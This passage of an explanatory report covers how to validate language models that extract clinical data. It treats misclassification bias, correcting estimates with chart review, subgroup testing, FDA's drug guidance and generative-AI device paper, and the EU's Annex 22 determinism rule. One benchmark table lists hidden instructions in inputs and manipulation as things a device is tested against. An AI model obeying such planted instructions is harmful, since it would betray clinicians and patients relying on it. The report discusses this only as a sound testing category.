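| Misses 5% with the new drug and 40% with the old | 95 | 120 | 0.79 |
| Misses 5% in both groups, with 2% false alarms for the new drug and 0.5% for the old | 293 | 239 | 1.23 |

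Missing the same share of cases in both groups doesn't change the ratio, which is why *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data* accepts low sensitivity for ratio estimates if specificity is high. It does change absolute numbers, so the new drug seems to prevent 70 cases instead of 100. An equal rate of false alarms pulls the ratio towards 1 because it adds almost the same number of false cases to both groups, which can hide a good drug's benefit but can't make the drug look harmful.

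Errors that differ between the groups can do that, as the last row shows. Epidemiologists call these errors differential misclassification, and the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, distinguishes them from errors that are equally likely in both groups. They could easily arise here, because doctors may write "watch for bleeding" more often when a drug is new, and the model may mistake the warning for an event. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that looks for rashes after a new antibiotic, and adds that the model's error rate must not change with the length of the hospital stay.

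A model can also mislabel the treatment, and the resulting bias then depends on whether its errors are related to the outcome. The clearest measurement of this comes from outside medicine. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model label 35,618 job adverts as remote or not, then compared their salaries. Fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs were mislabelled as remote, so the model would have passed an ordinary precision check. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it found. The missed jobs tended to have long adverts that mentioned remote work only once. The estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% with the model's labels and 15% after correction. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

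A hospital could have the same problem if its sickest patients have the longest notes and the model misses a drug mentioned once on page 40. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. In Farahat's data, the uncorrected interval excluded the true value in all 200 resamples.

### Correcting the estimate with checked records

In the last row of the table, the model flagged 293 patients on the new drug and 239 on the old. Suppose experts read 100 flagged charts from each group and confirm 32 for the new drug and 80 for the old. The corrected counts are 293 × 0.32 = 94 and 239 × 0.80 = 191, and the ratio returns to 0.49. The experts have to check each group separately, because pooling the charts would give one precision for both groups, which would multiply both counts by the same number and leave the ratio at 1.23.

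Misses are much harder to correct. About 9,700 patients on the new drug were not flagged, and only five of them had a severe bleed. If the experts read 500 of these charts, they will probably find no cases, but there could still be up to 58 missed cases among the unflagged patients. As with the rare metastases, it is more efficient to read mostly charts with some sign of the event, such as a transfusion. *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling* (2025) recommends such uneven sampling when a team can check only a small share of the records.

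The reviewers shouldn't see the result being studied. In Farahat's study, one person's labels for job adverts rose with salary about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the difference could be due to chance. The records checked also have to be representative of the rest. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) deals with a study whose confirmed diagnoses came from autopsies, and people whose families agree to an autopsy may differ from other patients.

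Corrections of this kind work in broader tests. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that uncorrected model labels led to false findings in 30 to 38% of analyses, compared with the usual limit of 5%. One correction method lowered the rate to 5% with only 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, however, analyzing those labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed findings. A team that can review 1,000 charts should check whether the model's labels still improve the analysis.

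### CLEAR-Med: accept, repair or abstain

Correction happens after the fact. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, describe a record-level check for generated queries, called CLEAR-Med. Researchers ask questions in plain English about a table of 532 newborns whose brains had lacked oxygen around birth. The system then works in four steps:

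1. A ChatGPT model writes a query, runs it and drafts an answer. The system stores all three.
2. Ordinary software checks that the query only reads data, uses the right cohort and columns, and has a denominator. It also checks the arithmetic, units and permitted ranges.
3. If the draft passes, a Claude model reviews it against a card of clinical rules that people wrote beforehand. It can accept the draft, ask for a repair or abstain.
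4. A repair means a new query, which goes through every check again. The reviewing model can't supply a number itself. After a second failure, or if the reviewing model is unavailable, the system gives no answer.

The proof by Dehkalani and colleagues shows only that every answer the system releases satisfies all the properties its software checks, provided that the checks are correct. Suppose 200 infants received cooling treatment and 20 never came back for follow-up. If 90 had a normal outcome, the rate is 45% among all 200 infants or 50% among the 180 with a known outcome. The software can enforce one of these denominators if the rules specify it. If they don't, both answers have a valid denominator and correct arithmetic, and only the Claude model might flag a problem. No check on the query would detect an outcome entered wrongly in the table.

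So far the team has tested only the first step. It asked 25 questions five times each, and 83 of the 125 draft answers were correct (66.4%, confidence interval 48.0 to 83.2%). Drafts were always correct for simple counts, but only half the time for questions with several conditions, which most resemble cohort definitions, and 30% of the time for comparisons between groups. The scoring was also lenient for cohort work, since a count could be 5% off and still pass. Nobody yet knows how many of the 42 wrong drafts the later steps would stop, or how many correct ones they would withhold. The full test should report both numbers, because a system could avoid all wrong answers by always abstaining.

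### Cohorts that change between runs

On the 12 CLEAR-Med questions with a percentage as the answer, the highest and lowest answers from the five drafts differed on average by 79% of the correct value. If the correct answer were 40%, that would be a gap of about 32 percentage points. When a model selects a cohort, a tester can measure this kind of variation in the patients selected, their characteristics and the study's result.

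Comparing the sizes of two cohorts is a poor substitute for comparing their members. Goldstein and colleagues show that a method with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% reports a prevalence of exactly 25% when the true prevalence is 25%, even though 30% of the patients it selects don't have the disease. The Jaccard index compares members by dividing the number of patients in both cohorts by the number in at least one. Two runs that each select 1,000 patients and share 900 have an index of 900 ÷ 1,100, or 0.82. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared patients by the size of the smaller cohort.

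The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index can differ greatly. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, used both to compare queries from an older GPT-4 model with reference cohorts at a Seoul hospital. For type 2 diabetes, the overlap coefficient was 1 but the Jaccard index was 0.03, because one cohort lay entirely inside another that was roughly 30 times as large.

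For the second level, *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* compares two versions of a cohort by subtracting the share of patients with each characteristic in one from the share in the other. If 30% of patients have kidney disease in one run and 24% in the next, the model has probably applied a criterion differently.

The study's result needs its own test because a few patients can change it substantially. Suppose one run selects 1,000 patients, 50 of whom died, and the next run leaves out ten of those who died. The Jaccard index is 0.99, but mortality falls from 5.0% to 4.0%. The team can build the cohort ten times, repeat the whole analysis on each version, and require that any differences in the results be too small to change the study's conclusion. For the study itself, the team should store one query or one list of patients before anyone looks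 at outcomes, so that researchers can't pick the run with the result they prefer.

May, Greß and colleagues (2025) repeated a whole analysis in this way in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 160 invented letters about lung cancer patients, extracted survival times and wrote the code for the survival curves. In 12 runs, no curve differed noticeably from the true one. However, as with Flatiron's data, matching curves can hide errors in individual records. In a subgroup with certain mutations, the median time to progression was 26 months instead of the correct 28.

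The survival analysis used only clean letters, so its stability on realistic records is unknown. In a separate test, May and colleagues planted a typing error, a contradiction and a gap in each of 40 letters. The typing errors did no harm, but the contradictions and especially the gaps substantially reduced the number of correct entries. When the model first flagged problems for a person to review, nearly all of the planted contradictions and gaps were resolved.

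The model also counted patients directly from the letters, with errors that rarely exceeded 1.5%. The methods section defines this error as a share of all the letters read, but the results section describes it as a share of the correct count. By the first definition, an error of 1.5% in 240 letters is three or four patients, which is large if the true cohort has only 20.

### Testing by subgroup

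A model can meet its overall target and still miss many patients in one group. Suppose it finds 95% of 800 patients under 75 but only 70% of 200 older ones. Overall sensitivity is 90%. If 10% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones die, true mortality is 16%, but mortality in the cohort is 14.7% because it has too few older patients. Flatiron's lower sensitivity for patients aged 75 and over could have this effect.

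CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from an American coalition on AI in health care, recommends comparing the share of missed patients between groups. It also lists a measure that compares how often the model selects patients from each group, but this is less useful for finding a disease, because the disease may be more common in one group. The framework suggests that outputs should match exactly in more than 99% of repeated runs. This is too lenient for a rare disease, because 1% of the 100,000 patients in the hospital example is 1,000 people, as many as have the disease.

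Some gaps between groups come from the definition rather than the model. The study of validity diagnostics looked at an eye inflammation, and one of its definitions required a second diagnosis code between 31 and 365 days after the first. Such a rule removes many false cases, but also patients who died, moved away or couldn't afford another visit. CHAI recommends checking whether some groups have fewer measurements or more missing data before building a model on the records.

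Subgroup tests need enough true cases in every group. If a random sample contains 20 older patients with the disease and the model finds 14, its sensitivity in that group could be from about 46% to 88%. The team should decide beforehand which groups matter to the study, sample extra charts from the small ones, and set a pass mark for each.

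## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

In the cohort examples, the study team chose its own pass marks. If a drug company submits the same kind of data with an application for a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has to find the data credible. The FDA documents that matter most for language models are a draft guidance from January 2025 on AI in drug applications and a discussion paper from August 2026 on generative AI in medical devices, neither of which is binding.

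### Which route applies

An extraction pipeline falls under the drug route when its output serves as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, gives the example of processing large real-world datasets to assess outcomes. The device route covers software with its own medical purpose, such as a program that reads a patient's notes and recommends a new insulin dose. Some software that advises professionals is exempt. One condition for exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.

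| Use of the model's output | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Counting bleeding events for a drug application | Drug |
| Telling a doctor or patient what to do | Device, unless exempt |
| A registry's annual statistics | Neither |
| A hospital's study of its own patients, not meant for FDA | Neither |
| Drafting the text of a drug application | Neither |

The draft guidance excludes drug discovery, as well as internal work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. AI scribes may also fall outside the device route. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the discussion paper notes that documentation tools may not be devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, has campaigned for several of the discussion paper's ideas.

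The route depends on the use, so the same field can move from one row of the table to another. The breast cancer registry in the worked acceptance test needs nothing from FDA while it publishes statistics. If a drug company later submits the registry's metastasis field as evidence, it will have to explain how the registry tested the field. A registry that might sell its data should keep the prompt, the test records and the reviewers' answers from the start.

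### The seven steps for one trial endpoint

Suppose a company runs a randomised trial of the new blood thinner from the cohort section, with 10,000 patients on each drug. A language model reads the patients' hospital notes and records whether each patient had a severe bleed within a year. FDA's draft sets out seven steps for showing that such a model is credible.

Step 1 is to define the question of interest, which here is "Which participants had a severe bleed within a year of their first dose?" The company has to decide what counts as severe before testing.

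In step 2 the company describes the context of use, which covers what the model does, how the company will use its outputs, and what other evidence will help answer the question. In the trial, the model's entries could go straight into the analysis, or physicians could read every chart the model flags and a sample of the others.

The choice affects step 3, the assessment of model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how significant and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. FDA rates the two separately, and the consequence rating does not depend on how anyone uses the model. The first two rows below are FDA's examples, and the last two apply the same reasoning to the bleeding endpoint.

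| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
| A model checks how full each vial is, and staff also measure a sample from every batch | Low | High | Medium |
| The model's bleeding entries go straight into the analysis | High | High | High |
| Physicians read all flagged charts and a sample of the rest | Lower | High | Medium, if the sample is large enough |

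The sample in the last row is essential because physicians who read only the flagged charts will remove the false alarms but won't see the bleeds the model missed.

FDA's medical example is about harm to people in the trial. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted this in its comments on the draft and asked FDA to clarify whether the framework also covers risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. Wrong entries for the bleeding endpoint would harm nobody in the trial, but enough of them could make a dangerous drug look safe.

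### What goes into the plan

An acceptance test belongs in step 4, the credibility assessment plan. FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for riskier models but gives no figures, so the company has to propose its own pass mark. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early.

The test records should be independent of the development records, for example by coming from another health system. With a language model, the development records include any notes the team used to refine the prompt. The plan should describe the method that produced the reference answers and how well that method performs. Having two people abstract each record, as Flatiron does, would provide both. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If people work with the model, the test should measure their combined performance.

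The draft's only guidance on nondeterminism is that repeatability and reproducibility studies may help quantify the uncertainty of outputs. A draft European rule for drug factories, covered in the next section, is much stricter.

The company could derive its pass mark from the result it wants to protect. Suppose it expects 100 bleeds on the new drug and 200 on the old one, a risk ratio of 0.50, and could tolerate an estimate of 0.55. If the model finds every bleed and has the same false alarm rate in both groups, that rate can be at most about 0.22%:

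(100 + 9,900 × 0.0022) ÷ (200 + 9,800 × 0.0022) = 121.8 ÷ 221.6 = 0.55

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.22%, reviewers would have to check about 1,360 charts of patients without a bleed and find no false alarms. They would have to do this in each treatment group, since doctors may write differently about a new drug.

Reducing the model's influence takes less work. A model that misses 5% of bleeds and has a 2% false alarm rate would flag 679 patients across the two groups. Physicians could read all 679 charts and remove the false alarms. As in the cohort section, the missed bleeds wouldn't change the ratio if the model missed the same share in both groups. The company could test whether it did on a sample of unflagged charts.

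FDA asks that the plan identify the dataset the developer used for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. This is difficult for anyone who uses a commercial language model, because vendors rarely disclose this dataset in detail. In the draft, FDA asks for information only "as applicable" and in proportion to the risk, so a less detailed answer may sometimes be enough. But for high-risk models, FDA may request everything on its list and more.

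### Carrying out the plan and judging the result

The company then carries out the plan (step 5) and writes a report on the results and any deviations (step 6). If someone rewords the prompt after seeing the first 50 test charts, the company should record the change in the report, but to meet the standards of an acceptance test it should also start again with fresh charts.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. A model that falls short doesn't have to be abandoned. The draft lists five possible responses:

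- give the model less influence by adding other evidence
- make the assessment more rigorous or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject the context of use or revise it

This is more flexible than the pass-or-fail rule in the registry example, and it makes sense for a trial that can't be repeated. But it also lets a company reinterpret a bad result. The flexibility does less harm if the company decides beforehand how it will respond to each result, as Garza and colleagues did for their hospitals. A more rigorous assessment also can't mean drawing new samples until one passes.

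FDA notes that it usually assesses AI in drug applications on locked data, produced at one point in time. A company that extracts all its endpoints in a single run after the trial therefore avoids most of the problems that changing models would cause if it extracted endpoints monthly for three years.

### Health-record data, the ten principles and the status of the draft

The AI draft requires data to be relevant and reliable, where reliable means accurate, complete and traceable. It refers readers to a guidance on health records and insurance claims that FDA finalised in July 2024. That guidance distinguishes a variable's conceptual definition, such as "a severe bleed", from its operational definition, the rule used to find it in the data. The operational definition needs validation, and the most rigorous method is to check the variable for every patient. Where this isn't feasible, a company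 can check a sample and report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

When AI extracts variables from free text, the study protocol should state the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, and the measures used to validate it. In the bleeding trial, if physicians read all 679 flagged charts, they would verify every positive entry but only a sample of the other 19,321 entries.

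The January 2025 guidance was still a draft in the summer of 2026. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* listed it as a draft in June, and the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) still called it a draft in late August.

FDA's web page also lists ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, which the agency developed with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026. The principles are human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to standards, a clear context of use, expertise from several disciplines, data governance and documentation, sound model development, risk-based performance assessment, life cycle management, and clear information for users. Several repeat parts of the draft, and none gives a number or a test method. They are useful to a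 company mainly because the American and European agencies now use the same vocabulary, so one plan could be the starting point for discussions with both.

### A discussion paper for devices

On 18 August 2026, FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. FDA says it doesn't propose policy changes, set expectations for future submissions, or address whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years later.

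It is unclear whether FDA has authorised a generative AI device. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics names one, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so the two sources may differ on what counts as a generative AI device.

The paper proposes a risk grid much like the one for drugs. One axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is the software's activity, which has four levels in Innolitics' account:

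1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit is high, though both only provide information. FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating. A summary that lists a patient's past bleeds would be at the first level, but ending it with "stop warfarin" would move it to the second. Software for patients may rate higher on consequences than software for clinicians because patients can't check the output.

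Covington points out that the grid doesn't help developers determine whether a product is a device, doesn't specify how much evidence each part requires, and doesn't correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Ten things to benchmark

The paper compares evaluating a device to evaluating a doctor. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) was the first to report this approach. Examiners don't test a doctor on every situation that might come up, and nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every possible input. The FDA therefore suggests testing against a broad set of benchmarks, then confirming the results in clinical settings, then monitoring the device. The developer would choose the relevant benchmarks from ten elements, which Innolitics lists.

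| Group | Element | What a test would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Escalating too late, too little or too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Hidden instructions in the input, manipulation, long conversations; refusing too much also fails |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
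| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions |
| Clinical skill | Quantities | Dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
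| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
| Agents | Planning and use of tools | Noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible actions |

The eighth element covers run-to-run variation. For a tool that extracts mentions of brain metastases from clinical notes, a repeated-run test would send the same note several times. In a paraphrase test, it makes more sense to reword the note than the prompt, because the prompt is fixed in the product, while doctors may word the same finding as "no evidence of metastasis", "no mets" or "brain clear". A test of input order would put the MRI report before the clinic letter and then after it.

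Testers should keep the results for repeated runs of the same wording separate from the results for different wordings. Suppose a tester writes 200 notes in three wordings each and runs every version three times. If two runs of the same wording disagree 2% of the time and runs of different wordings disagree 6% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from the wording, and repeating calls or lowering the temperature would do little to reduce it. The sample is still only 200 notes, however many times each is run, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

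The FDA wants developers to test the finished device as configured for use, not just the underlying model. The paper also raises the idea of shared benchmarks, which could let reviewers compare products. It acknowledges that public benchmarks have a weakness, because the answers may have been in the model's training data.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in practice, so FDA adds five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

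1. a retrospective evaluation on inputs from past patients
2. shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but nobody involved in the care sees its outputs
3. encounters with trained actors who play patients
4. clinicians' adjudication of outputs on real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

The paper says a device "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The first two forms would suit an extraction pipeline even where FDA doesn't regulate it. Most of the tests in the cancer and substance use sections were retrospective. A shadow deployment would also test the pipeline on current notes, including any that come from new templates or new staff, before an error could reach a patient or a dataset.

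### A clinician panel, a median clinician or an LLM

When there is no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice can determine whether a device passes. If three clinicians are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). A device that is right 95% of the time would be more accurate than the median clinician but less accurate than the panel.

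I think the median clinician is the fairer comparison for a tool that does work one clinician would otherwise do alone. But as with Flatiron's tests, matching a typical person on a difficult variable may not be good enough for the intended use. A panel is also still needed to determine how often the median clinician is right. FDA asks commenters how developers should set sample sizes for such designs.

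The people who grade the outputs should be independent of the company that submits the device and the developer of the model. According to Innolitics, the paper states that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A device built on a GPT model therefore could not use another OpenAI GPT model as its judge.

Innolitics concludes that FDA would accept an LLM judge that is independent and qualified. That seems a reasonable reading, but an independent judge isn't necessarily accurate. In the census of AI scribes, GPT-5.5 as the only judge would have flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A developer whose device used a Gemini model could have picked either as an independent judge and obtained very different error rates. Choosing the judge in advance and checking it against human experts matter at least as much as which company made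 it.

Innolitics also expects large savings. It suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then training a judge on those to annotate the rest. In the worked acceptance test, however, the judge saved far fewer expert reviews when errors were rare.

### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. They came from patients, care providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

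Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is convincing for benchmarks and model design, but less so for errors that depend on local records, because a developer can't see a hospital's new note template unless the hospital shares it.

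The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid but recommends that FDA refine it and exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

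Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires. This is the most important open question for acceptance testing, because a grid that requires more evidence for riskier devices is of limited use if nobody knows what result counts as passing. The bleeding trial suggests one way to set that threshold, by starting from the harm or bias that is acceptable for the use and working back to an error rate.

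### Less proof before marketing, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's 2019 guidance, *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals*, already describes when the agency may accept greater uncertainty if controls after marketing balance it.

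Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before marketing and more on monitoring afterward. It reasons that monitoring covers the model version in use and the patients it is used on, while a study before marketing covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Large studies cost money before a product earns any, which can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics would benefit from the change, since it builds such test systems for clients, but the evidence on language models supports part of its argument. Suzuki found that some labels changed between days under the same model name, and no study before launch could catch a vendor's later update.

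The best argument against the trade is that patients are exposed to errors while the evidence is being collected. Suppose a device gives patients 10,000 answers a week and 1% of them are harmful. If independent clinicians review 60 answers a week, they need five weeks to review 300. By then the device has given 50,000 answers, about 500 of them harmful. A test on 299 cases before launch, with no errors allowed, would have taken about as many reviews, harmed no patients, and had a 95% chance of stopping this device.

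One monitoring method the FDA mentions is to repeat the benchmarks periodically and compare the results with the thresholds set before marketing. If those thresholds were too lenient, the device could pass every repeated test and still be unsafe.

The trade looks reasonable for outputs whose errors are mild and easy to notice, such as advice on a rash. Where errors could have severe consequences, I would want the 299 cases before launch, and shadow deployment can supply them from current patients. Monitoring should still follow, because it is the only way to catch changes after launch. The trade is a poor fit for extracted data, even when each error is mild. A patient may complain about bad advice on a rash, but nobody complains about a wrong entry in a dataset, so monitoring will find it only if someone regularly checks a sample against the charts.

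## The draft European rule against nondeterministic models

A European draft on AI in drug factories treats run-to-run variation as a reason to exclude a model, while FDA's draft guidance on drugs treats it as something a company may need to measure. The European draft, *Annex 22*, came out for comment in July 2025 and would add six pages to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines and checking their quality. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of inspection authorities. According to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), it grew out of a revision of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general.

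Annex 22 covers the manufacture of medicines, so it would not bind a hospital, a cancer registry or a company that extracts trial outcomes from patients' notes. But it is the clearest statement so far from a regulator that nondeterminism disqualifies a model, and a hospital or a trial inspector could easily adopt the same rule for clinical data.

### Which models the draft allows

The draft covers machine learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications.

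Companies may still use language models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. Drafting a training leaflet would probably be non-critical. Copying laboratory results into a production batch record would be critical, because a wrong digit there damages data integrity. This task closely resembles clinical data extraction.

### What a permitted model has to pass

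A camera system that accepts or rejects filled vials illustrates the requirements for permitted models. The last column applies the same requirements to the metastasis field in the breast cancer registry.

| Requirement in the draft | Vial camera | Metastasis field |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use and all common and rare inputs, by subgroup | Clear and brown glass, cracks, particles, loose caps | Each hospital, short and long files, patients with and without metastases |
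| Set acceptance criteria before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces | If human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, the camera must too | The model's error rate can't exceed the abstractors' |
| Use representative test data that played no part in development, with highly reliable labels | New vials that several experts have examined | Unused patient records, each read by two abstractors |
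| Log a confidence score for each output and consider "undecided" when it is very low | A blurred photograph goes to an inspector | An unclear note goes to an abstractor |
| Monitor performance and check whether the inputs have changed | A lamp grows dim | A clinic adopts a new note template |

Most of this matches the worked acceptance test, but the controls on test data are stricter. The company has to log who opens the test data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record how many times it has used the data. The usage record would reveal whether a team had tried twenty prompts on the same patients. The draft also requires a review of the features behind the model's decisions. For the camera, a heat map could show whether the model reacted to the crack or to a reflection. The draft gives no error rates or sample sizes and requires only enough data to achieve "adequate statistical confidence".

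To meet the requirement to match the old process, an organisation must know how well that process works. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. Clinical data teams are better placed because researchers have published record abstraction error rates for decades.

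A company can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. It then has to define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. For critical processes, the person may have to check every output.

### The argument for requiring determinism

The draft states the condition without defending it. The argument behind it is probably something like this:

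1. Auditors can check a result only if someone can reproduce it.
2. Only a deterministic model gives reproducible results.
3. Critical decisions must be open to audit, so only deterministic models may make them.

The first premise is too strong, because auditors regularly check results that nobody can reproduce. A laboratory test may use up its sample, and an operator can't repeat a past decision with the same knowledge and state of mind. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) defines an audit trail as a record that "allows reconstruction of the events" by which someone created, changed or deleted data. To reconstruct how a model's entry got into a database, an auditor needs the stored note, prompt, model version, settings and output, and the name of anyone who approved it. The auditor can then check whether the entry is correct by comparing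 it with the note, even if the model wouldn't produce the same entry again.

Stored outputs are enough only if the log is complete. If a model wrongly accepts a defective batch in 5% of runs, an employee who runs it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and could store only that run. A deterministic model would reject the same input all ten times. With a nondeterministic model, the software must log every run automatically, and the company must set a rule in advance for which run counts.

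An error also takes fewer runs to investigate when the model is repeatable. If the model's output varies for the same input, finding out whether one sentence in a note changed the answer might take 50 runs with the sentence and 50 without it, instead of one of each.

### Language models can be deterministic

If "reproducible" means identical, the second premise is correct, but it doesn't justify excluding all language models. Suzuki's server gave identical outputs once it used batch-invariant arithmetic. Even random sampling is repeatable on such a server if the software stores the seed, the number that determines the random draws. A hospital or drug company could download a model, freeze it and run it this way. The system would meet both of the draft's conditions, but the draft would still exclude it from critical uses because it is a language model.

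Outputs can still change on a different GPU model, so the company would have to treat new hardware as a change to the system, and the draft already requires companies to evaluate every system change. Commercial services are much harder to control. Most of those Suzuki tested changed labels between runs, so the draft's assumption is largely right for them.

Deterministic models can also be inconsistent, because they are guaranteed to give the same output only for identical inputs. Two photographs of the same vial never match in every pixel, so a deterministic camera system could accept the vial in one and reject it in the other. A deterministic language model could record a different entry when a doctor words the same finding differently. A company that tests only by repeating identical inputs won't find either problem.

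### Random error in the laboratory

The conclusion also conflicts with how drug companies treat other sources of variation. Drapeau gives the example of cell-based potency assays, which measure a drug's strength by its effect on living cells. The results inherently vary, and companies control that variation with defined performance limits, acceptance criteria and checks that the assay is working.

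Suppose such an assay has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the laboratory rejects any batch that measures below 85% of the intended potency. A batch with a true potency of 100% would fail a single measurement 6.7% of the time, and a batch with a true potency of 70% would pass equally often. If the laboratory averages four independent measurements, the standard deviation halves and both risks fall to about 0.1%. The laboratory can use the assay for a critical decision because it knows how much the results vary.

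An acceptance test for a language model needs many more reference cases than an assay does. A laboratory can include a sample of known potency in each assay run, and if that sample reads ten points too high, the other results are probably too high as well. But a language model that correctly handles 20 notes with known answers could still fail on the next note because of an unusual phrase.

A deterministic model can also be consistently wrong, like the stable system that made the same errors on every run. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a similar failure at a drug company. An AI tool rated the risk of deviations, incidents in which production went wrong. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found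 that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high.

The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while the other site did packaging. It gave lower ratings when familiar words such as "sterile" were missing. Bhandari doesn't say whether the tool was deterministic, but identical outputs would only have made the error more consistent. The draft's requirements for subgroups and input monitoring could have caught the error. Reviewing every output did not catch it, so any hospital that relies on clinicians' signatures could miss similar errors.

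### The regulators' best reply

Regulators could reply that nondeterminism is only part of the problem. Drapeau, who thinks the debate focuses too much on varying outputs, describes validation as a claim that the system in use tomorrow is sufficiently connected to the one tested yesterday. That is hard to establish for language models because their outputs vary, companies can't inspect the training data, a confident answer may be false, and the vendor can change the model without the customer noticing. Requiring determinism excludes most systems with this combination of problems, and an inspector can check for determinism by running the same input again. The strictness also makes sense in a factory, where one wrong decision can release a whole batch of defective medicine and patients can't detect the defect.

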